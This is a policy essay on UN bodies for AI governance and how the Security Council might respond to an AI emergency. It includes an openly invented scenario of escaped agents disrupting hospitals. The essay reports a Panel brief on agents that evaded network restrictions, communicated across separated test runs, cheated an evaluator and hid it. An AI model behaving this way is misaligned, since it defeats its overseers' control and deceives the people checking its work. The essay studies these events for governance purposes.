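Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is the founding text for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss international cooperation and share lessons |
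| Who takes part | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, researchers and other interested groups |
| Products | One report a year, plus briefs on subjects the Panel chooses | A summary of each session by its two co-chairs |
| Calendar | Presents its report at the Dialogue and updates the Assembly up to twice a year | Up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |

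The resolution contains no voting rules for either body, which matters little because neither makes binding decisions. The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its members can, for example, explain what governments would learn from compulsory incident reports but cannot tell governments to require them.

The Secretary-General proposes the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their findings do not need UN approval, according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. The AI panel can therefore publish faster and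 more bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore findings they never agreed to.

Funding is a possible weakness. The Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue no new budget and invited voluntary contributions, including from the private sector. Donations must be publicly disclosed, but AI companies could still help fund the Panel that studies them.

The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven broad topics, from human rights to open-source software. Loss of control is not named, but it fits under "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and under human oversight. The co-chairs of the 2027 session are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which is the closest either body comes to making rules. The results will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on technology that first called for both bodies. The review falls in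 the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

### Where the non-military limit leaves a civilian accident

In the preamble to resolution 79/325, the Assembly confined the work of both bodies to "the non-military domain", which leaves out AI meant for military use.

Negotiators tightened the non-military limit over successive drafts. A June 2025 UN draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the phrase "non-military domain" to describe only the Global Digital Compact. The next draft applied it to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" AI outside the military. The final text extended the limit to everything the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue do.

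The limit depends on what an AI system is for, not on how much harm it causes. If a company's coding agent escaped and shut down power stations in three countries, the Panel could study the accident even though it had become a security crisis. The Panel has already acted on this reading. In September 2026 it published a brief on OpenAI's escaped agents and suggested that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security".

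Mixed cases are more difficult. An air force might run the same model as the company, or the escaped agent might enter a military network. The Panel could probably explain how the agent got out, but not examine the air force's copy or a government's plans to retaliate. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Council in November that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring. Such cases will therefore probably become more common. A lawyer could argue that a clause in a preamble only guides interpretation, but the Panel's members have good reason not to test that argument shortly before the Assembly decides on their future.

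### Military AI and autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly handles military AI separately, through its First Committee. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, the Assembly followed its December 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, with recurring discussions of the subject.

Autonomous weapons are handled in yet another forum, an expert group in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed there to start developing international rules. The experts have two years to draft a text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding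 agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

The decision is progress on weapons, but the talks do not cover a laboratory's general-purpose agent unless somebody turns it into a weapon.

### What the Panel has found

*‘The science is here’* (UN News, 2026) reports that the Panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers seven areas of AI. The Panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its warning of catastrophic harm is more modest than it sounds, because Bengio said only that science "currently cannot guarantee" against such harm, according to GDN Online. Scientists cannot guarantee that a new medicine is harmless either, but a drug company has to show a regulator its evidence before selling it, while most AI developers face no comparable test.

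The brief of 21 September goes further because the Panel had a real incident to examine. The Panel used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* traces the agents' behaviour back to May. Without anyone directing the individual steps, the agents got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

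The Panel's members drew the immediate lesson that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the graver one that current training methods can produce misaligned agents, which may knowingly break safety rules and hide it. Bengio said the three conditions for losing control that researchers had long warned about were now all present "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They concluded only that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. That conclusion is well supported and useful to the Council as a warning, but like the preliminary report, it does not provide the evidence needed for a general finding under Article 39.

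The brief came out ten weeks after the break-in ended. That is quick for a UN expert body, but in an emergency the Council would need an assessment within hours.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegates had less than a week to read the Panel's report beforehand. Two days after the session closed, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The next session is not until 2027, and the resolution does not provide for an emergency meeting.

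### Objections to the Panel

The sharpest published criticism of the brief comes from people who also want AI companies held to account. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated a company's failure as a failure of its AI. They say OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the limits weakly, so harmful shortcuts were to be expected. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel.

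Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. It explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but later describes agents as having "willingly" risked their own reward for the group. They regard the agents' written reasoning as plausible text, not evidence of intentions. They would rather make companies legally liable, which does not require accepting a disputed story about catastrophe. They criticise the Panel itself as opaque, too.

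They are right that OpenAI was responsible whatever its agents "meant", but their explanation does not reduce the danger. If agents predictably break out when they have a goal and weak limits, more capable agents will too. The Panel also defines loss of control by whether people can direct, constrain or stop a system, not by its motives. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful. But the Panel's members noted that it can be hard to prove what caused the harm and to decide what counts as reasonable care, and that losses may be too large for one firm to pay. Victims in a dozen countries would also have to find a court able to hear their claims.

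The United States objects more to the UN's authority than to the science. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach by the UN, although the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. It made the same argument when it warned the Council in September about a drift towards global governance. The Panel doesn't need American approval to work, but it would struggle without information from American companies.

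### What does not reach the Council

Under resolution 79/325, the Panel answers to the Assembly and presents its report to the Dialogue. Under this arrangement, the Assembly heard a briefing on 19 June 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The resolution does not mention the Security Council. Bengio briefed the Council as the Panel's co-chair in September 2026 because France, then the Council's president, invited him. The next president does not have to do the same.

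The Secretary-General's separate Scientific Advisory Board offers a shorter route to the Council, because it advises the one official who can force a Council meeting under Article 99. In a brief listed by the United Nations University, its members warned that deception by AI systems could result in loss of control. Like the Panel, however, the Board has no right to see a company's internal information.

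Council members passed up a chance to build a regular link with scientists when they negotiated their 2024 statement on science. Early drafts mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists, but negotiators removed both, according to Security Council Report. They also removed a reference to the need to "anticipate" scientific developments. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece returned to that idea in their own statement in December 2025, urging others to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks", the Stimson Center reports.

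Information about accidents is just as patchy. On 17 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents involving its agents, the first reports under a framework it had written itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to European regulators, but nobody has to report them to the UN. The Panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a strong argument for collecting the reports in one place.

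In *Aware but Unwired*, the NYU Center on International Cooperation suggested ways to close the five gaps it found in the Council's readiness for AI. Some of these suggestions would help with loss of control much more than others.

| Gap | Suggested remedy | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The Council has no structured access to technical expertise. | Recurring briefings on AI | High, if the briefers include the Panel |
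| Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries. | Include AI risks in country analysis | Low, since an escaped system may have no link to a country on the agenda |
| Existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-related harm. | Use the Council's expert panels to monitor violations | Some, if the experts can read system logs |
| It is unclear when AI counts as a threat to the peace. | Clarify how Article 39 applies | High, if the text covers accidents |
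| The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work. | Use AI in prevention and peace operations | Low |

The Center concludes that the Council mostly has the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them. This seems right for disinformation or sanctions evasion, which the Council's committees and missions already encounter. It is too generous for loss of control over AI, because the Council lacks technical staff and incident reports.

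### Ten options that avoid a veto

In March 2026, Security Council Report set out ten steps that would need no Council resolution. It designed several of them for cyberattacks, but they would work for AI accidents too. The right-hand column below lists likely resistance, inferred from what governments have said in earlier debates.

| Option | What it would need | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|
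| An informal expert group on technology | One or more members to organise it, with broad support | Russia, which could stay away but not block it |
| Shared voluntary commitments | A few members willing to coordinate their presidencies | None that could stop it, though interest may fade |
| More use of informal and closed meetings | One member to raise an incident or host a meeting | The state whose company is under discussion |
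| Formal meetings on particular incidents | A member's request, and nine votes if anyone objects | Russia, and China, which prefers specialised forums |
| Advice from the Secretary-General on linking the Council and the Assembly | A request in an Assembly resolution | Russia, and states wary of Council rule-making, such as Egypt |
| "Groups of Friends" linking the Council to other states | Interested governments outside the Council | Little |
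| Workshops on how technology affects the Council's existing subjects | A host government | Little |
| Secretariat briefings on technological threats to UN missions | A request by the Secretary-General | Little, if they stay with UN staff and operations |
| A guide to wording the Council has already agreed | Staff time in the Secretariat | Members that dislike being held to old texts |
| A working group of companies, researchers and campaigners | Organisations willing to run it | States that keep such groups out of the cyber talks |

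Only the expert group was clearly under way by December 2026. It is modelled on two earlier groups, a British initiative on protecting civilians from 2009 and a German-led one on climate from 2020. Diplomats in the civilians group hear from UN officials, usually before the Council renews a peacekeeping mandate, and do not negotiate texts. The chairs of a technology group could circulate a summary without everyone's consent. The climate group also shows the limits of this approach, because it gave members a place to discuss the subject but Russia vetoed their climate resolution in 2021.

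The Council also tends to drop AI when its presidency changes, which voluntary commitments could fix. In 2021 Ireland, Kenya and Mexico promised to prioritize women, peace and security during their consecutive presidencies, and more than 20 current and former members later joined them. Members interested in AI could promise an annual debate and leave a handover note for the next president. But members followed through unevenly on the 2021 promises, and such promises last only as long as their supporters stay interested.

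For a real accident, the most practical option is probably "any other business", a standing item in the Council's closed consultations. A member can generally raise a matter there without unanimous agreement, and the discussion leaves no public record. The United States might speak more frankly about an American company there than in a televised meeting. But countries outside the Council, including those the system had damaged, would not hear what it said.

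### Who would assess, set norms and respond

Security Council Report cites small arms as an example of how the Assembly and the Council can share a subject. In 2001 governments at a conference called by the Assembly adopted a programme on marking, tracing and controlling guns. Alongside that programme, the Council used its own powers to impose arms embargoes and to mandate peacekeepers to disarm fighters. Cooperation developed slowly. The Council first debated small arms in 1999 but didn't adopt a general resolution on them until 2013. In 2005 the Secretary-General proposed a small committee to connect the two bodies, but it was never set up.

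Under a similar division for AI, the Panel would assess the danger, the Assembly would set norms with help from the Dialogue, and the Council would respond to emergencies. Many governments could accept this. Brazil asked for much the same split in 2023, and Switzerland has told the Council that rules of behaviour in cyberspace are the Assembly's responsibility. The comparison is weaker for the Council's role. The Council could act on guns because it was already dealing with the wars in which people used them, but an escaped AI system might appear in countries that were not on its agenda.

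Critics could also object that this division leaves no body likely to set binding rules and none assigned to check compliance. The Panel may not prescribe anything, the Dialogue ends in a summary, and the Assembly can only make recommendations. The Council could impose binding rules, but Egypt and others object to it acting as a legislature, and any permanent member can veto such rules. Without agreed rules to prevent accidents, the Council would be left to respond after they happen.

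The best defence of the arrangement is that the UN does not have to do everything. Governments could negotiate a treaty among themselves, and national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute already test frontier models and could share their results. This works for companies and governments that want to cooperate, but not when a government suspects that a rival's laboratory is hiding an accident, which is when independent checking matters most.

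### Proposals for a separate agency

An international agency could take on both missing jobs. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, suggested an authority that could inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict their release. It would leave less capable systems alone, which would keep inspections manageable. But the authority would have to keep moving its threshold as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

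Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues compared four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023): a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. The Scientific Panel roughly corresponds to the commission, but the UN still has no counterpart to the standards organisation.

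Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues designed such an organisation in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether those regulations met an international standard. Member states would ban imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The plan is easier for governments to accept because foreign inspectors would not enter their companies' laboratories, and trade would give them a reason to join. But the penalty depends on the largest markets taking part, because few countries would stop buying American software if the United States stayed out.

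An agency could also give the Council a formal channel for technical findings, which it now lacks. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) obliges it to notify the Security Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence, so its inspectors' findings can reach the Council without the help of a sympathetic Council president. An AI agency with the same duty could send the Council a confirmed report of an AI system's escape on the day it happened. Governments set up the IAEA within four years of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, but its chief sponsor was the United States, which opposes new global controls on AI.

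The Assembly could make a smaller change without creating a new agency. When it reviews the Panel's mandate in the session that opens in September 2027, it could ask the Panel to send urgent findings to the Security Council's president and invite companies to report incidents to the Panel. The Assembly could adopt both requests by majority vote, and no state could veto them.

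## A worked case: an AI emergency brought to the Council

This case is invented. On the morning of Tuesday 26 January 2027, a company notices that AI agents from one of its internal tests are running on computers in several countries. Hospitals in Colombia, Kenya and Malaysia have lost access to patient records and are cancelling operations. The company cannot say whether it can stop the agents. The company is American in the first version, and two variants change the origin of the model.

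This scenario uses the Council's real membership. Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe join in January 2027, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Holds Election of Non-permanent Members of Security Council*. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay until the end of 2027, Star-Telegram (2026) reported. Liberia presides in December 2026, so the alphabetical rotation gives Portugal the presidency in January and Russia in February. Russia, which has doubted since 2023 that the Council should deal with AI, would take over the presidency six days into the emergency.

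### How fast the Council has moved before

| Emergency | First Council meeting on it | First resolution on it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, August 1990 | Same day | Same day |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Next day | Next day |
| Shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine, July 2014 | Next day | After 4 days |
| Hamas attack on Israel and the Gaza war, October 2023 | Next day, in private | After 39 days |
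| COVID-19, from the WHO's description of it as a pandemic in March 2020 | After 29 days | After 112 days |
| Ebola in West Africa, from the WHO's first outbreak report in March 2014 | After 179 days | Same day as the meeting |

The Council can meet within a day when something sudden and visible happens. How soon it passes a resolution depends much more on whether a permanent member has interests to protect. A cyberattack on hospitals would be sudden and visible, but its cause might stay unclear for days.

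The time the Council takes to consider a civil war varies widely. *Civil conflict and agenda-setting speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) reports that members met on Libya six days after the 2011 uprising became an armed conflict, but took more than ten years to put Uganda's war on the agenda. Of 84 countries that had an armed conflict between 1989 and 2019, only 43 came up in formal Council deliberations, according to *Selective Attention*, and Sri Lanka's long civil war never did.

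### Tuesday: who finds out and who tells the UN

The company's engineers probably understand the problem first. Hospital staff see only that their computers have failed, and most likely suspect criminals.

The company has to decide whether to tell only the American government or to warn hospitals and foreign governments as well. With patients at risk, it should warn them all. Its lawyers may want to wait, because the first facts are often wrong and an admission could be expensive. But a hospital can disconnect its machines without knowing the full story, and a false alarm would disrupt its work for a day. At the September 2026 meeting, Sam Altman asked for secure channels that would include operators of critical infrastructure, Xinhua reported. In this case nobody has built those channels yet, so the company has to find the telephone numbers itself.

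Nobody has a duty to tell the UN. The United States has its incident channel with China, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would receive such a warning or what the recipient would do next. American officials might hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness, but they would do better to call, since Chinese officials who found the agents on their own networks could mistake them for an American operation.

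### Wednesday: who asks for the meeting

By Wednesday, technical agencies in Colombia and Malaysia have compared their logs, and the company has confirmed that the agents are its own. Colombia, as a Council member, can ask for a meeting. Kenya and Malaysia, as UN members, can refer the matter to the Council, and the Secretary-General can send it a letter under Article 99.

Colombia has victims and evidence, but its request would look like a complaint against the United States, which could respond with pressure over trade or aid. A letter from the Secretary-General would seem less hostile, but any new Secretary-General would have been in office for less than four weeks, and the UN might not have appointed one yet. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group said in December that a "vacuum at the top of the U.N." was becoming more credible by the day, ABC News reported. A caretaker would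 probably hesitate to use such a rarely used power against the wishes of the United States.

Colombia should therefore make the request, and Kenya and Malaysia should add their names so that Colombia does not face the United States alone. If all three are afraid to act, the Secretary-General's letter becomes essential, whoever holds the office.

Portugal, as president, then decides when the Council meets. Binder and Golub write that the president has to call a meeting within fourteen days of a request, but can delay it if they sense a lack of agreement. In December 2014 the Council met on North Korea eleven working days after members had asked, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, and Australia was among those who remarked on the delay. The same wait in this case would put the meeting on 11 February, well into Russia's presidency.

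Portugal could let American officials speak frankly in closed consultations on Thursday morning, then invite Kenya and Malaysia to a public meeting at 3 p.m., 54 hours after the company's discovery. If the agents acted at the average pace of the July 2026 break-in, calculated from Stanciuc's figures, they would have taken nearly 8,000 actions by then.

### Thursday: the vote on the agenda and the briefing

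The United States might not want to be seen opposing a meeting about hospitals, but suppose it objects and forces a vote, and Russia sides with it. China, France and Britain would probably vote for the meeting. So would Colombia, as a victim, and Latvia and Liberia, which have pressed the Council to take AI seriously. Austria and Portugal have little reason to refuse. That makes eight votes, one short of the nine needed.

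The ninth vote would have to come from Bahrain, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kyrgyzstan, Trinidad and Tobago, or Zimbabwe. Bahrain is a military ally of the United States, and Kyrgyzstan is a military ally of Russia, so both might abstain. Zimbabwe is the most likely, because it is close to China and has long quarrelled with the United States over sanctions. These are guesses based on past speeches and alliances, but they show that the outcome could depend on a government that has said little about AI.

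Binder and Golub's study of 276 episodes of civil conflict is mildly encouraging. It found that civilian casualties and effects on neighbouring countries brought a conflict to the Council sooner, and that the elected members' interests could affect the speed more than those of the permanent members. These findings may not carry over to an AI accident, but this one has harmed civilians in three countries, and the vote still needed would come from an elected member.

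Once the Council adopts the agenda, Portugal needs someone to brief the members. The company's engineers know most about the agents, but they have commercial and legal reasons to sound confident. A co-chair of the Scientific Panel would be independent but would have seen only what the company had released since Tuesday. Colombian health officials know which hospitals are working again but not why.

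Portugal should invite all three and have members ask both the company and the victims how many machines were still affected an hour earlier. If the company's number is much lower than the victims', members should not rely on its promise that the worst is over.

### Thursday night to Monday: the draft and the vote

France and Colombia now draft a text. A press statement would be quickest, but it would bind no one. A resolution could be strong or mild.

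In the strong draft, the Council finds a threat to the peace and orders the United States to make the company keep the system switched off, preserve its logs and give the affected countries access to its engineers. This would put the duty on the government best able to carry it out. The United States would almost certainly veto the draft, even if the other fourteen members voted in favour.

The mild draft names no country and makes no finding. It asks all states to isolate affected machines, share technical information and refrain from retaliating while engineers investigate, and expires after thirty days. The same nine members could pass it if the United States and Russia abstained, and Trinidad and Tobago might add a tenth vote.

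The American government would have one good reason to abstain. Its company cannot enter a hospital in Nairobi and disconnect a computer, so it needs other governments' help, and the mild draft would have the Council ask for that help with no admission of fault. But American officials might see even this text as a first step towards global governance. Their easiest course would be to ask for a few more days while the company works on the problem, and members would probably agree. Russia takes the chair on Monday and will then control the timetable.

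The Council would most likely issue a short press statement by the weekend. It might adopt a mild resolution in the second week, unless engineers had stopped the agents by then and members had lost interest.

### Who carries out the decision

The Council has no engineers to send, so national cyber agencies would have to pass its requests to hospitals, network operators and firms that rent out computing power.

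Each government could act alone, which is quickest in countries with good technical staff, but some would wipe machines that hold evidence others need. Alternatively, a single coordinator could keep one list of affected systems and issue one set of instructions. The United States would not give its company's data to an agency it distrusted, so an American and a Colombian agency might have to share this role. They could use the UN's contact directory for cyber incidents to reach governments that have named a contact.

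Much can go wrong before the process gets that far.

| Step | Likeliest failure | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | The company treats the event as an ordinary outage. | Hospitals in two countries report the same fault, and the company has published nothing. |
| Request for a meeting | The victims and the Secretary-General wait for each other. | Letters reach the Council but do not ask for a meeting. |
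| Setting the time | Portugal keeps looking for agreement. | The next day's programme lists no meeting. |
| Agenda vote | The sponsors cannot find a ninth vote. | An undecided member suggests private consultations instead. |
| Briefing | The company gives assurances that nobody can check. | It counts the machines it has cleared but not those still affected. |
| Draft text | Members argue about blame. | They have agreed on the requests but not on the preamble. |
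| Vote | The sponsors fear a veto and hold the draft back. | A final text circulates, but nobody asks for a vote. |
| Carrying it out | The text gets no further than foreign ministries. | A day later, network operators have received no instructions. |

### If the model is Chinese and anyone can download it

In this variant, a Chinese developer has published the model's weights, and a company in a third country that has no veto has built its agents on them. The Chinese developer did not run the test and cannot switch the agents off.

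The agenda vote becomes easier. The United States has not objected to the Council discussing AI, and it would probably welcome a meeting about a Chinese model. Even without the support of China, Russia, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe, eleven members could vote in favour.

The argument would then move to the wording of the resolution. American diplomats would want it to name the Chinese developer, and China would veto it if it did. China could reasonably answer that the company that ran the test was responsible. This would be much like the quarrel over COVID-19 and could last as long.

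The Council could still act through the country where the test took place, which has no veto. It could order that country's government to secure the company's computers and hand over the logs, and China would have little reason to object if the text left out the model's origin. This variant therefore offers the best chance of a binding order. But the order would achieve less than one to a company that had kept its model private, because other people already hold copies of the weights and could run similar agents. Members would still need to ask every state to watch for such agents. The developer could help by explaining how the model behaves, but would be more likely to do so if nobody had accused it.

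### If nobody knows where the agents came from

Here no company has come forward, and the affected governments suspect an attack by another state. No Council member would want to be seen blocking a meeting, partly because doing so would look like a confession. All fifteen members might adopt the agenda.

The closest precedent is flight MH17. Four days after the airliner was shot down, the Council, including Russia, unanimously demanded that investigators have safe access to the crash site. It did not say who was responsible. A year later, Russia vetoed other members' proposal for a tribunal to try suspects.

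Members should copy the first step and postpone the second. They could ask every government to check whether its companies or agencies were running such agents, to preserve the evidence, and to promise not to retaliate before technical experts had compared their findings. A permanent member might still weaken the text because it feared the agents were its own. But agreement will probably get harder once anyone proves where the agents came from, so the sponsors should ask for a vote within days.

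The main danger in this variant is a wrong accusation. If a government cites intelligence that it will not show to anyone, other members should treat its claim as a lead to follow up and keep the claim out of the resolution.

| | American company | Chinese open-weight model | Unknown origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely votes for the agenda | 9, if Zimbabwe agrees | 11 | 15 |
| Text most likely to fail | An order to the United States | A text naming the Chinese developer | An accusation against a state |
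| Best text that could pass | A request to all states | An order to the country where the test took place | A call to share evidence and not retaliate |
| Likely date of a resolution | Second week, or never | First or second week | First week |

### What the Council could add to direct calls

In the first two days, nearly all the useful work would happen through direct contact. An engineer at the company can call a hospital's technicians within minutes, and two governments can exchange logs without a vote. If Washington or Beijing suspected an attack by the other, a call would be much faster than a Council meeting. It would help if the officials already knew each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge the two governments to talk regularly before they need to.

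The Council would matter more to countries that are not on those calls, such as Kenya. A company short of engineers might well help its largest customers first. But at a public meeting, Kenya's ambassador could ask the American ambassador when help would arrive, and the answer would go on the record. A joint call for restraint from all five permanent members would also reassure a frightened government more than a private denial from the member it suspected.

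A binding Council decision could also help a government that is willing to cut off a foreign firm's servers but fears that doing so would break a trade agreement. The decision would override the agreement, but a request would not, which is a drawback of choosing the mild draft.

Finally, calls tend to stop when the hospitals reopen, but Binder and Golub describe a place on the Council's agenda as "sticky" because members cannot easily remove a subject they have formally taken up. Months later, Colombia could use the agenda item to ask what the company had changed before it ran its next test.
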